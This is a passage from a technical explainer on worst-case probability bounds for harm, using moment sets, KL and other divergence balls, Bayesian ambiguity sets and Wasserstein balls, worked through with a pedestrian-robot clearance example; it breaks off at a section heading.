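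The formula $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\mu^2)$ is a one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality. The textbook version limits the probability of being $k$ or more standard deviations from the mean, in either direction, to at most $1/k^2$. Contact is 5.64 standard deviations below the robot's mean, so the textbook bound is 3.15%. Bertsimas and Popescu trace the sharper one-sided inequality to an exercise in a 1937 book by Uspensky and find it strange that later textbooks ignored it.

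An engineer who assumed that clearances follow a normal distribution with the same mean and variance would put the probability of contact below 1 in 100 million. The difference between that and 1 in 33 comes entirely from the assumed shape. The robot's worst case stays within the range, and a robot that usually keeps its distance but sometimes fails to detect a person would behave much like it. So the bound here doesn't quite fit a common criticism of Chebyshev's inequality, reported in *Tight Tail Probability Bounds for Distribution-Free Decision Making*, that only pathological distributions with an unbounded range reach it.

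For several measurements at once, Bertsimas and Popescu prove that if the harm region $S$ is convex, the upper probability is

$$\frac{1}{1+d^2}, \qquad d^2 = \inf_{x \in S}\,(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is now the vector of means and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix. The number $d$ is the distance from the mean to the nearest harmful point, measured in standard deviations and adjusted for correlation. Suppose a robot's stopping distance is a reaction distance (mean 0.3 m, standard deviation 0.05 m) plus a braking distance (mean 0.5 m, standard deviation 0.1 m), and that harm means a total of 1.2 m or more. If the two are uncorrelated, the bound is 7.2%. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 12.3%, and an analyst who doesn't know the correlation has to use that figure.

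Zero correlation is a much weaker assumption than independence. The average of many independent errors is approximately normal, so it exceeds its mean by three standard deviations or more only about 0.13% of the time. Bertsimas and Popescu show that if we assume only that the errors are uncorrelated, the upper probability of such an excess is 10%, however many errors are averaged. A safety case that relies on errors averaging out therefore needs evidence that they are independent.

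### Letting a computer find the certificate

With more moments or awkward harm regions, a computer has to find $g$, and the difficult part is making sure that $g$ is never negative. In one dimension, a polynomial of degree $2m$ is non-negative everywhere exactly when

$$g(z) = v(z)^\top X\, v(z), \qquad v(z) = (1, z, \dots, z^m)^\top,$$

for some positive semidefinite matrix $X$, meaning a symmetric matrix for which $u^\top X u$ is never negative for any vector $u$. Similar conditions cover a polynomial that has to be non-negative only on an interval. Minimizing the average of $g$ subject to such conditions is a semidefinite program, which standard software solves efficiently. Bertsimas and Popescu show that a single program of this kind gives the exact bound for one variable with any number of known moments.

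In several dimensions with known means and covariances, $g(x) = x^\top H x + c^\top x + b$, which is non-negative everywhere exactly when the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} H & c/2 \\ c^\top/2 & b \end{pmatrix}$$

is positive semidefinite. If harm means that a linear or quadratic function $h(x)$ is at least 0, the solver can make $g$ at least 1 on the harm region by finding a number $\tau \ge 0$ for which $g - 1 - \tau h$ is non-negative everywhere.

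Small additions can make the exact problem NP-hard, which means that probably no efficient method solves every case. Bertsimas and Popescu prove that this happens when the analyst specifies third moments in several dimensions, or specifies second moments and requires all the measurements to be non-negative. Analysts usually respond by accepting only functions whose form shows that they are non-negative, such as sums of squares. The resulting bound is always valid but may be larger than necessary.

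Loureiro and Cunis (2026) apply this approach to systems that change over time in *Worst-Case Probability Bounds for Finite-Horizon Safety under Moment Uncertainty*. They bound the probability that a system enters an unsafe region within a fixed time when the analyst knows its equations of motion but only some moments of its starting state, or intervals for those moments. Their certificate is a function $\omega(x,t)$ of state and time that is never negative, is at least 1 in the unsafe region, and never increases as the system moves. Any path that enters the unsafe region must therefore start where $\omega$ is at least 1, so the average starting value of $\omega$ bounds the probability of harm. A polynomial in the known moments bounds that average.

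Control engineers use similar functions, called barrier functions, to prove that a system never enters an unsafe region. Loureiro and Cunis's version proves only that entry is improbable, but requires less information about the starting state. Their work is partly motivated by satellite collisions, for which analysts often simulate paths from an assumed normal distribution that may be wrong. Only the starting state is random in their model, so it would suit a coasting satellite better than a robot among pedestrians who change direction.

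### What happens when sample moments count as exact

The robot's figures of 3.9% and 3.05% assume that the averages over 1,000 runs are the true averages. Listing more moments shows why this is risky. The bounds below all use the range from 0 to 2 m and assume that the sample moments are exact.

| Moments listed | Upper probability of contact |
|---|---|
| Mean | 3.90% |
| First two | 3.05% |
| First three | 0.31% |
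| First four | 0.28% |
| First five | 0% |

A single polynomial, $50(z-0.2)^2(z-0.5)^2(2-z)$, proves the bound in the last line. It equals 1 at contact, is never negative between 0 and 2 m, and averages zero over the test runs because it vanishes at all three observed clearances. Only the distribution of the test data matches the first five moments and the range, so the method returns to the naive estimate of zero, which 1,000 clean runs can't support.

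An analyst can get the same result by choosing the listed quantities after seeing the data. A score that is 1 at contact and falls linearly to 0 at 0.5 m averages 0.6% over the test runs, so 0.6% appears to be a bound. If the score reaches 0 at 0.2 m instead, the apparent bound is zero. The analyst should therefore choose the quantities before seeing the data and allow for error in each average.

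The allowance for the mean alone comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of independent bounded quantities. It gives 95% confidence that the robot's true mean clearance is at least 1.845 m. Using this lower value raises the bound on contact from 3.9% to 7.8%.

### The Delage–Ye set

Delage and Ye (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems*, allow for error in the mean and covariance together. Their set contains every distribution on the given range that satisfies

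$$(\mathbb{E}_Q[Z]-\hat\mu)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} (\mathbb{E}_Q[Z]-\hat\mu) \le \gamma_1, \qquad \mathbb{E}_Q[(Z-\hat\mu)(Z-\hat\mu)^\top] \preceq \gamma_2 \hat\Sigma,$$

where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\Sigma$ are the sample mean and covariance, and $\preceq$ means that the inequality holds in every direction. For a single measurement, the true mean has to lie within $\sqrt{\gamma_1}$ sample standard deviations of the sample mean, and the average squared distance from the sample mean can be at most $\gamma_2$ times the sample variance.

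The certificate $g$ is still a quadratic above the loss, but the bound it gives is calculated differently. *Globalized distributionally robust optimization based on samples* (Li and Xing, 2022) restates the dual, in which the solver averages $g$ using the sample mean and a variance inflated by $\gamma_2$, then adds a penalty. For one measurement, the penalty is $\sqrt{\gamma_1}$ times the sample standard deviation times the steepness of $g$ at the sample mean. The penalty increases with steepness because a small error in the mean would change the average of a steep $g$ a lot.

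Delage and Ye also show how large the two parameters must be. Suppose that no outcome can be more than $R$ true standard deviations from the true mean, and that there are $N$ independent runs with $p$ measurements each. In Li and Xing's restatement, the set contains the true distribution with probability at least $1-\delta$ if $N$ is large enough and

$$\gamma_1 = \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha-\beta}, \qquad \gamma_2 = \frac{1+\beta}{1-\alpha-\beta},$$

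$$\alpha = \frac{R^2}{\sqrt N}\left(\sqrt{1-\frac{p}{R^4}}+\sqrt{\ln\frac{4}{\delta}}\right), \qquad \beta = \frac{R^2}{N}\left(2+\sqrt{2\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}\right)^2.$$

For the robot, contact is the possible outcome furthest from the mean, so $R^2$ is about 31.8 if we use the test moments in place of the true ones. At 95% confidence and 1,000 runs, $\alpha$ is 3.1. Both denominators are then negative, so the theorem gives no ambiguity set. They become positive only at about 11,000 runs. With 100,000 runs and the same sample moments, $\gamma_1$ would be 0.010, $\gamma_2$ would be 1.48, and the upper probability of contact would be 4.6%.

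A safer robot needs more runs, because a smaller variance puts contact more standard deviations away and the number of runs needed grows roughly with $R^4$. At 95% confidence, certifying a collision risk of at most 1 in 1,000 by this method would take about 150 million runs, even with the most favourable variance. Counting collisions instead would take about 3,000 runs, if none occurred.

Part of this conservatism comes from the proof. *Data-Driven Robust Optimization* (2014) notes that the thresholds come from a general-purpose inequality and that smaller thresholds can give the same guarantee. The choice of inequality can matter even with unlimited data. According to *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021), an earlier error bound for the covariance did not fall to zero as the sample grew, and the paper derives one that does.

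*Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement* (2021) replaces the two parameters with one, the greatest allowed Gelbrich distance between the true and estimated moments. For a single measurement, this distance is $\sqrt{(\mu-\hat\mu)^2+(\sigma-\hat\sigma)^2}$. A limit of 5 cm would raise the robot's bound from 3.05% to 4.0%, but the analyst would still have to justify the 5 cm.

The range also needs a justification. The robot's range is obvious because the clearance stops at 0 and 2 m, but many measurements have no clear limit. A range that is too narrow can exclude the true distribution, and an unlimited one can make the worst case very pessimistic. Li and Xing compromise by defining a core region from the data and limiting the average distance of outcomes from it.

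### Adding information about shape

Many of the worst-case distributions have odd shapes, so knowing something about the distribution's shape can lower the bound considerably. A distribution is unimodal if its density rises to a single peak and then falls. *Ambiguous Risk Constraints with Moment and Unimodality Information* (Li, Jiang and Mathieu, 2016) combines unimodality with known moments to bound both CVaR and the probability of a violation.

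For a single measurement, unimodality multiplies the one-sided Chebyshev bound by 4/9 if harm lies more than about 1.3 standard deviations from the mean. This is the one-sided Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality. It lowers the robot's bound from 3.05% to 1.36%, again with exact moments.

Any unimodal distribution with its peak at $c$ is a mixture of uniform distributions on intervals with one end at $c$, possibly with some probability at $c$ itself. In the proof, the certificate $g$ therefore only has to average at least the fraction of each such interval that counts as harm, instead of lying above the 0–1 loss at every point. This weaker condition allows a $g$ with a lower expected value.

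To apply this to the robot, the analyst first has to extend the clearance scale below zero, for example by recording how much further the robot would have travelled if the person hadn't been in the way. A unimodal distribution can have a lump of probability only at its peak, so if the scale stops at 0, the assumption gives exact contact a probability of zero whatever the tests showed. In the worst case on the extended scale, about 96% of runs have a clearance of 1.98 m, and the rest are spread evenly between −0.99 m and 1.98 m.

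Whether unimodality is reasonable depends on how the robot fails. If collisions are near misses that went slightly further, a single peak is plausible. If they occur because the robot didn't detect someone, there may be a second peak at contact, and 1,000 clean runs are weak evidence against a small one. The shape assumption would then exclude the failure the analyst wants to bound, so it needs support from engineering knowledge as well as a histogram.

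### More data doesn't remove the ambiguity

More runs make the estimated mean and variance more accurate, but the ambiguity set would still be large even if both were known exactly. If the robot completed a million runs without a collision and its mean and variance stayed the same, the two-moment bound would still be 3.05%, while the 95% confidence limit from the collision count alone would fall to 0.0003%. Even after 1,000 runs, that limit is 0.30%, about a tenth of the moment bound.

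The distribution that gives the 3.05% figure has a probability of about 3 in 100 trillion of producing 1,000 clean runs, but it stays in the set because its mean and variance match the data. A set defined as a neighbourhood of the test data excludes this distribution if the radius is small enough. Constraining more moments also shrinks the set, but each added moment has its own estimation error.

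Moments are still the right choice when they are all the analyst has. A supplier may publish only the mean and standard deviation of a braking distance, and a satellite tracking service may provide an estimated position with a covariance matrix. The analyst then cannot build a neighbourhood of the data without first assuming a distribution. Moments can also make the calculation easier in high dimensions, since the formula $1/(1+d^2)$ requires only a covariance matrix and the nearest harmful point.

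These bounds can also help when conditions change. Suppose the robot moves to a new city where its mean clearance is at least 1.922 m and its variance at most 0.1163 m². The 3.05% bound then holds there, however much the distribution differs from the test site's in other respects. The operator still has to verify both moments on the new streets, with an allowance for error.

Whether such a bound is useful depends on the limit the operator has to meet. A two-moment bound of 3.05% would satisfy a limit of 5% if the moments were accurate enough. To meet a limit of 1 in 1,000 with the same mean, the clearance would need a standard deviation of about 6 cm, but in the tests it was 34 cm.

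## Bounding harm with a Kullback–Leibler ball

A Kullback–Leibler (KL) ball contains every distribution that doesn't reweight a nominal distribution $P$ too much. The nominal distribution may be the test data, a fitted model or a simulator. For outcomes that can be listed, the divergence of $Q$ from $P$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \sum_z Q(z)\ln\frac{Q(z)}{P(z)},$$

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous outcomes. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The ball of radius $r$ contains every $Q$ with $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) \le r$. It is closed and convex, so it is a credal set.

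The radius limits how much evidence each run can give, on average, for a distribution $Q$ in the ball over $P$. If runs follow $Q$, each adds an average of $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ nats to the log-likelihood ratio of $Q$ to $P$. For a distribution at the edge of the ball, the likelihood ratio typically takes about 300 runs to reach 20 to 1 if the radius is 0.01, and about 30 runs if it is 0.1.

### The dual bound and the worst-case distribution

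To find the worst-case expected loss, pick any number $\alpha > 0$ and reweight the nominal distribution towards high losses:

$$Q_\alpha(z) = \frac{P(z)\,e^{\ell(z)/\alpha}}{\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\ell(Z)/\alpha}]}.$$

The divergence of any $Q$ from $Q_\alpha$ can't be negative, and writing it out gives

$$0 \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q_\alpha) = \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) - \frac{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Z)]}{\alpha} + \ln \mathbb{E}_P[e^{\ell(Z)/\alpha}].$$

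Multiplying by $\alpha$, rearranging and using $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) \le r$ then bounds the expected loss under every member of the ball. The smallest such bound is exact:

$$\sup_{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le r} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Z)] = \inf_{\alpha>0}\left\{\alpha r + \alpha \ln \mathbb{E}_P[e^{\ell(Z)/\alpha}]\right\}.$$

The bound is exact because, at the best $\alpha$, the distribution $Q_\alpha$ usually lies on the edge of the ball and has an expected loss equal to the bound. But if the ball is large enough to contain a distribution that always produces the worst outcome $P$ allows, the supremum is the loss from that outcome. In *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, Watson and Holmes (2015) reach the same exponential form by subtracting a multiple of the divergence from the expected loss and maximizing the result.

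With the robot's test data as the nominal distribution and the loss still defined as 2 m minus the clearance, the expected loss is 0.078 m. The worst-case expected loss is 0.131 m at a radius of 0.01 and 0.271 m at a radius of 0.1. At the smaller radius, the worst-case distribution raises the share of runs with a clearance of 0.2 m from 1% to 1.8% and the share with a clearance of 0.5 m from 4% to 6.5%.

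Any $\alpha$ gives a valid bound, so $\alpha$ is a certificate, like the function $g$ for a moment set. To check the 0.131 m, a reader can set $\alpha$ to 3 m, average $e^{\ell/3}$ over the test runs and compute the bound, which matches to three decimal places.

The calculation needs only an average under the nominal distribution, but that average must be finite. With an unbounded loss and a heavy-tailed nominal distribution, $\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\ell/\alpha}]$ can be infinite for every $\alpha$. The worst-case expected loss is then infinite for every positive radius. Replacing the distribution with a finite sample still gives a finite number, which hides the problem. Probabilities of harm don't have this problem, because the 0–1 loss is bounded.

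### One equation for a harm event

For the 0–1 loss, the exponential reweighting multiplies the probability of every harmful outcome by one factor and that of every harmless outcome by another. Only the total probability of harm matters. If it is $p$ under the nominal distribution, the upper probability is the largest $q$ that satisfies

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} \le r.$$

The left-hand side is the divergence between two Bernoulli distributions, which describe a single yes-or-no outcome. It increases as $q$ rises above $p$, so trying a few values of $q$ is enough to solve the equation.

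| Nominal probability of harm | Upper probability, $r = 0.01$ | Upper probability, $r = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 8.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.82% | 3.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.38% | 2.3% |
| 0.0001% | 0.16% | 1.2% |

Suppose the robot touches someone in 0.1% of simulated runs. At a radius of 0.01, the worst-case distribution makes contact about eight times as likely and reduces the probability of every other outcome by less than 1%.

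Cutting the simulator's estimate a thousandfold, from 0.1% to one in a million, lowers the bound only about fivefold. For the upper probability to be 1 in 1,000 at this radius, the simulator's estimate would have to be about 1 in 60 million. Kuhn and colleagues report that Hu and Hong convert limits on the probability of violation into stricter nominal limits in this way. A radius that seems small for ordinary losses can therefore be very large for rare harms. If a developer's simulated collision rate is already low, reducing it further does little to lower the bound unless there is also evidence for a smaller radius.

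### Harm that the centre rules out

If an outcome has probability zero under $P$, any $Q$ that gives it a positive probability has infinite divergence from $P$, so no KL ball of finite radius around $P$ contains such a $Q$. Contact never occurred in the robot's 1,000 test runs, so a KL ball around the test data gives contact an upper probability of 0 at any finite radius. This holds even at a radius of 4.7, where the ball contains a distribution under which the robot passes within 0.2 m of someone on every run.

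This also affects coverage. A robot with a true contact rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of showing no contacts in testing, and when that happens the ball excludes the true distribution, however large its radius. With finely measured continuous outcomes, the ball always excludes it, because the true distribution puts probability on values that no test run produced.

Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018) make this objection to divergence balls in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, particularly when there are many uncertain quantities or few data. A finite sample from a simulator can reintroduce the problem even if the simulator gives harm a positive probability. A sample of 1,000 runs from the 0.1% simulator has the same 37% chance of containing no contact, in which case the computed bound would be zero. The analyst should use the simulator's exact probability of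 harm if it is available, or draw enough runs to estimate it well.

### Reversing the divergence

The analyst can instead admit every $Q$ with $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) \le r$. This divergence averages the log ratio under the nominal distribution, so an outcome that $P$ rules out adds nothing to the sum directly. Its cost comes from the probability that $Q$ must take from the other outcomes. If $Q$ gives unseen outcomes a total probability of $\varepsilon$ and scales everything else down by $1-\varepsilon$, the divergence is $-\ln(1-\varepsilon)$. The upper probability of unseen harm is therefore

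$$1 - e^{-r}.$$

For the robot, this is 1.0% at a radius of 0.01 and 9.5% at a radius of 0.1. When the ball is centred on the simulator that gives contact a probability of 0.1%, the reversed direction gives bounds of 1.4% and 10.0% at the same two radii, compared with 0.82% and 3.7% for the original direction.

Kuhn and colleagues call the reversed ball a likelihood ambiguity set. When $P$ is the record of $N$ independent runs with a finite list of possible outcomes, the set contains every distribution under which the record's likelihood is at least $e^{-Nr}$ times its maximum over all distributions. This is Halpern's cut-off for discarding implausible members of a credal set. For 1,000 runs, the 5% cut-off corresponds to a radius of 0.003 and gives the same 0.30% limit on contact as before. Guaranteeing coverage for the whole distribution, not just the contact rate, requires a larger radius.

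The worst-case expected loss again comes down to a search over one number. For any $\eta$ at least as large as the greatest possible loss,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Z)] \le \eta - e^{-r}\exp\left(\mathbb{E}_P[\ln(\eta-\ell(Z))]\right)$$

for every $Q$ in the reversed ball. This follows from Jensen's inequality, by which an average of positive numbers is at least as large as their geometric mean. For the robot's clearance loss at a radius of 0.01, the best choice of $\eta$ is about 3.5 m and the bound is 0.136 m. The original direction gave 0.131 m. The two directions thus nearly agree on the average shortfall in clearance, while one puts the upper probability of contact at 0 and the other at 1%. An analyst who compares them only on average losses could easily miss the difference.

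Watson and Holmes prefer the original direction, partly because its worst-case distribution has a simple form. They also state, incorrectly, that for equally weighted samples the reversed divergence is never smaller than the original. If a distribution gives half its probability to one of 1,000 samples and spreads the rest evenly over the others, its divergence is 2.76 nats in the original direction and 0.69 in the reversed one. When a harm is rare, the reversed ball allows it a higher probability than the original ball does.

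The reversed ball also has a weakness, because it treats all unseen outcomes alike. The limit of $1-e^{-r}$ applies equally to a light touch and a fatal crash. The ten near approaches don't affect this limit, which would be the same if the robot had never come within 1 m of anyone. Because all the unseen probability can go to the worst outcome on the analyst's list, the worst-case expected loss can depend heavily on what is on that list.

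### Smoothing the centre

The other repair keeps the original direction but gives unseen harm some nominal probability, which can be done simply by adding imaginary runs to the data. With one extra run at each of the robot's four possible clearances, the nominal probability of contact is 1 in 1,004, and the upper probability is 0.81% at a radius of 0.01. At the same radius, half an extra run at each clearance gives an upper probability of 0.62%, and a thousandth of a run gives about 0.16%. The real data are the same in all three cases, so the differences come entirely from the imaginary runs.

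Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann mention a less arbitrary version by Jiang and Guan, who replace the data with a kernel density estimate. This spreads each observation over nearby values, so near approaches now add to the probability of contact. Suppose we add normal noise with a standard deviation of 10 cm to each recorded clearance and count anything at or below zero as contact. The nominal contact probability is then 0.023%, almost all of it from the ten runs at 0.2 m, and the upper probability at a radius of 0.01 is 0.48%. With a standard deviation of 5 cm, the nominal probability falls to about 1 in 3 million and the upper probability to 0.14%.

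The amount of smoothing is therefore a safety assumption. It is easiest to defend when it represents something physical, such as sensor error or variation in where pedestrians step. A simulator that includes the ways the robot can fail is better still, because it gives the analyst a reason for the nominal probability of harm. Without such a model, the reversed ball is the safer default for raw test data, because it doesn't need an invented probability.

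### Chi-squared and total variation balls

KL divergence belongs to a family called $\phi$-divergences. Each uses a convex function $\phi$ with $\phi(1)=0$ to penalize the ratio of $Q$ to $P$:

$$D_\phi(Q,P) = \mathbb{E}_P\left[\phi\left(\frac{Q(Z)}{P(Z)}\right)\right],$$

plus a charge for any probability that $Q$ gives to outcomes $P$ rules out. The charge per unit of probability is the slope that $\phi$ approaches at large ratios. Kuhn and colleagues list these slopes for the common divergences. The slope is infinite for KL divergence and for Pearson's chi-squared, which uses $\phi(s) = (s-1)^2$, so neither ball admits new outcomes. It is 1 for the reversed KL divergence and 1/2 for total variation, which uses $\phi(s) = |s-1|/2$.

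| Ball | Contact, centred on test data | Contact, centred on the 0.1% simulator |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) \le 0.01$ | 0 | 0.82% |
| $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) \le 0.01$ | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Pearson's chi-squared $\le 0.02$ | 0 | 0.55% |
| Total variation $\le 0.01$ | 1.0% | 1.1% |

The same radius allows different amounts of reweighting under different divergences. The chi-squared radius in the table is twice the KL radius because, for small reweightings, the chi-squared divergence is about twice the KL divergence.

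A chi-squared ball amounts to a penalty on variance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no member of the ball has an expected loss above

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(Z)] + \sqrt{r\operatorname{Var}_P[\ell(Z)]},$$

and the bound is exact as long as the reweighting that reaches it leaves no outcome with a negative probability. At a radius of 0.02, this gives 0.126 m for the robot's clearance loss. A KL ball behaves similarly when its radius is small. Watson and Holmes show that as the exponential reweighting begins, the expected loss rises at a rate equal to the variance of the loss, which makes $\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] + \sqrt{2r\operatorname{Var}_P[\ell]}$ a good approximation for small $r$. It is a poor one for rare harms. For the 0.1% simulator at a radius of 0.01, it gives 0.55%, well below the KL ball's true upper probability of 0.82%, so a safety case shouldn't use it as a bound.

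For a total variation ball, the worst-case expected loss depends on CVaR instead. The worst distribution in a ball of radius $d$ moves probability $d$ from the best nominal outcomes to the worst possible one. Its expected loss is $d$ times the largest possible loss, plus $1-d$ times the CVaR over the worst share $1-d$ of nominal outcomes. For the robot with $d = 0.01$, this is 0.098 m, the same as the Choquet integral.

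The CVaR for the worst share $\beta$ of outcomes is the worst-case expected loss over distributions that multiply nominal probabilities by at most $1/\beta$. These distributions all lie within a KL radius of $\ln(1/\beta)$ of the nominal one, so the worst-case expected loss over that KL ball, known in finance as entropic value at risk, is at least as large as the CVaR. For the worst 5% of the robot's runs, the entropic value at risk is 1.60 m and the CVaR is 1.56 m.

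Kuhn and colleagues point out that much of the literature follows Ben-Tal and co-workers in requiring every distribution in these balls to assign zero probability to any outcome that has zero probability under the nominal distribution. With that rule, even a total variation ball around the robot's test data gives contact an upper probability of zero. Analysts who use software for these balls therefore need to know whether it applies the rule.

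### Balls over outcomes and balls over world models

So far, the ball has contained distributions over what happens in a run. An analyst may also be unsure which world model is right and hold a posterior distribution over models, which weights each model using prior beliefs and the data. Distributions in a KL ball around the posterior can weight the models differently, but each model's predictions stay the same.

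Suppose each model is a possible contact rate, and an analyst considered all rates equally probable before the robot's 1,000 clean runs. The posterior mean is 1 in 1,002, or 0.10%, which is also the predicted probability of contact on the next run. A ball of radius 0.01 around this prediction gives an upper probability of 0.82%, while a ball of the same radius around the posterior gives 0.11%. At a radius of 0.1, the upper probability is 3.7% for the ball around the prediction and 0.15% for the ball around the posterior.

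The ball over models can't give the higher figure. Reweighting the models by at most $r$ nats changes the distribution of outcomes by at most $r$ nats, so the ball over outcomes contains every distribution that the ball over models allows, along with others that it doesn't. To predict contact in 0.8% of runs, the analyst would have to put most of the weight on rates that the clean record makes very improbable, which takes far more than 0.01 nats.

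Whether to use a ball over models or a ball over outcomes depends on which errors are possible. A ball over models guards against misplaced confidence within the family of models, for example because of a poor prior. Every member is still a mixture of those models, so if they all give brake failure in the wet zero probability, every mixture does too. A ball over outcomes allows for errors from any source, provided that the nominal distribution gives the harmful outcome some probability. A safety case that reports a KL radius should therefore also state whether the ball is over models or outcomes.

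Watson and Holmes center their ball on the posterior for the unknowns in the loss, which can be model parameters or future observations. They recommend KL divergence partly because, as they prove, it is the only divergence of its kind for which reweighting after each of two batches of data gives the same result as reweighting once after all the data. They regard the choice of radius as an open problem.

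Watson and Holmes take their first example, a fictitious decision about funding a vaccine, from Baio and Dawid. The model has 28 parameters, and its loss combines money with years of healthy life. Under the posterior, keeping the existing treatment has a slightly lower expected loss than vaccination, but its loss varies more. Even a very small KL ball reverses the ranking, because the worst case gives extra weight to the outcomes with the highest loss. When Watson and Holmes reweighted the posterior at random instead of adversarially, the existing treatment was still more likely to have the lower expected loss. The reversal therefore shows that the ranking is sensitive to errors in one direction, and the analyst still has to judge whether such errors are likely.

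The second example concerns when to start screening women for breast cancer and how often to repeat it. Watson and Holmes simulated 10,000 disease histories, using 2,000 posterior draws from an earlier analysis of trial data. They set the loss from one screen at a thousandth of the loss from clinical disease. Starting at 59 and screening every 15 months had the lowest expected loss, but starting at 55 with the same interval did better within a small KL ball. The leading schedules had such similar expected losses that the choice between them made little difference.

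Their distinction between a robust decision and a robust loss is useful for harm bounds. A developer who must keep collisions below a legal limit needs the worst-case figure to be stable, even if the ranking of two controllers changes. Someone choosing between the controllers should use the worst-case difference between their losses, with both losses computed under the same distribution, as Watson and Holmes also suggest. Comparing separate worst cases can mean judging each controller under a different distribution.

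### Bayesian ambiguity sets

An analyst can use a posterior over models to decide where to centre a ball over outcomes. Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2024), in *Decision Making under the Exponential Family*, propose two such sets. In both, $\Pi$ is the posterior and $P_\theta$ is the distribution of outcomes under model $\theta$:

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(Q\,\middle\|\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Pi}[P_\theta]\right) \le r \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Pi}\left[\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_\theta)\right] \le r.$$

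The predictive set, on the left, is a KL ball around the average of the models. The expected-divergence set, on the right, contains every $Q$ whose average KL divergence from the models is within the radius. Because KL divergence is convex, the expected-divergence set is never larger than the predictive set at the same radius.

Dellaporta and her co-authors show that the expected-divergence set has a simple form for exponential families, which include the normal, exponential and Bernoulli distributions, when the prior has a matching form. The average distance splits into two parts:

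$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Pi}\left[\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_\theta)\right] = \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_{\hat\theta}) + G.$$

Here $P_{\hat\theta}$ is one model from the family, and $G$ is a non-negative number that measures how much the models under the posterior disagree. The set is therefore an ordinary KL ball of radius $r - G$ around $P_{\hat\theta}$, and it is empty if $r$ is less than $G$. For the robot's contact rate, the probability of contact under $P_{\hat\theta}$ is 0.056%, and $G$ is 0.0004. When $r = 0.01$, the upper probability of contact is 0.63%, compared with 0.82% for the predictive set.

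At a fixed $r$, more disagreement among the models makes $G$ larger and the remaining ball smaller. An analyst who used the same radius for every data set would therefore get the least protection from $r - G$ when the data are least informative, so the radius has to allow for $G$.

The authors compared their sets with a method by Shapiro and colleagues, which computes a separate worst case around each model and averages the results. That average doesn't correspond to any single worst-case distribution. In the main newsvendor experiment, each unsold unit cost 3 and each unit of unmet demand cost 8. Each method was used to set an order quantity from 20 days of demand data, which was then tested on 50 new days. The authors repeated this 500 times.

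With normally distributed demand for five products, both new sets could beat any setting of Shapiro's method on both the mean and the variance of the cost. In the single-product tests, the advantage appeared mainly when the computer drew only 25 or 100 samples from the models and had mostly disappeared at 900, so much of the benefit seems to come from easier computation. Balls around the raw data did better than the Bayesian sets at 25 samples but worse at 900.

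A second experiment used 1,363 weeks of returns on 28 Dow Jones stocks. In each of 109 windows, each method fitted a normal model to 52 weeks of returns, chose a portfolio and held it for the next 12 weeks. The expected-divergence set matched Shapiro's method on the mean and variance of returns and took about 0.01 seconds per problem instead of several seconds. It is fast because, for a normal nominal distribution and a linear loss, the worst-case expected loss has a closed formula, the mean plus $\sqrt{2(r-G)}$ standard deviations. The predictive set did worse than both because its nominal distribution has heavy tails and had to be replaced with samples.

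### When every model in the family is wrong

Errors in a Bayesian posterior carry over to the ambiguity sets built from it. *Decision Making under Model Misspecification* (Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas, 2025) illustrates this with a normal model and data that contain 20% outliers, which pull the posterior away from the true distribution. The true distribution's expected divergence from the models is 0.42, compared with only 0.17 for a wrong distribution with a larger mean. Any expected-divergence set large enough to include the true distribution therefore also includes the wrong one, and a set with a radius of 0.3 includes the wrong distribution but not the true one.

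Their repair changes both the centre and the distance. The new centre comes from a posterior that doesn't assume the model family is right and is less sensitive to outliers. The new distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between a function's averages under two distributions, taken over a class of smooth functions. By this measure, the true distribution is closer to the centre (0.55) than the wrong one is (0.65). This ball can also include distributions that allow outcomes the fitted model rules out.

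In newsvendor tests, demand averaged 25, and up to 20% of the training data, on average, was replaced with outliers around 75. The two KL-based sets did better than the new one without outliers, but the new set gave the best balance of mean and variance with 10% or 20% outliers. Contamination hardly affected the new set in a portfolio test with five assets, three of which had outliers. Solving one newsvendor problem with the new set took between 260 and 312 seconds, compared with less than 1.5 seconds for the KL-based sets. When demand for five products had two peaks, which the normal model can't represent, a ball around the raw data that used the same distance did slightly better than the new set.

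These experiments measure the later costs of decisions, not whether a stated bound held. They also treat outliers as errors that won't occur in use. In safety data, the outliers may be the most informative runs. The robot came within 0.2 m of someone in only 1% of its tests, and a method designed to resist contamination could discount those runs as noise. Before using such a method for a harm bound, the analyst should check the logs for whether the unusual runs came from recording errors or were real near misses.

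## Bounding harm with a Wasserstein ball

A Wasserstein ball contains every distribution that can result from moving the probability in a nominal distribution by a limited amount, where longer moves use up more of the limit. The robot came within 0.2 m of contact in its ten closest test runs, so moving a little probability from those runs to contact uses little of the limit. The upper probability of contact is therefore positive even though no test run ended in contact, and it depends on how close the near approaches were. In a KL ball around the test data, the closeness of those approaches has no effect on the upper probability of contact, whichever direction of the KL divergence the analyst uses.

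### Distance as a transport cost

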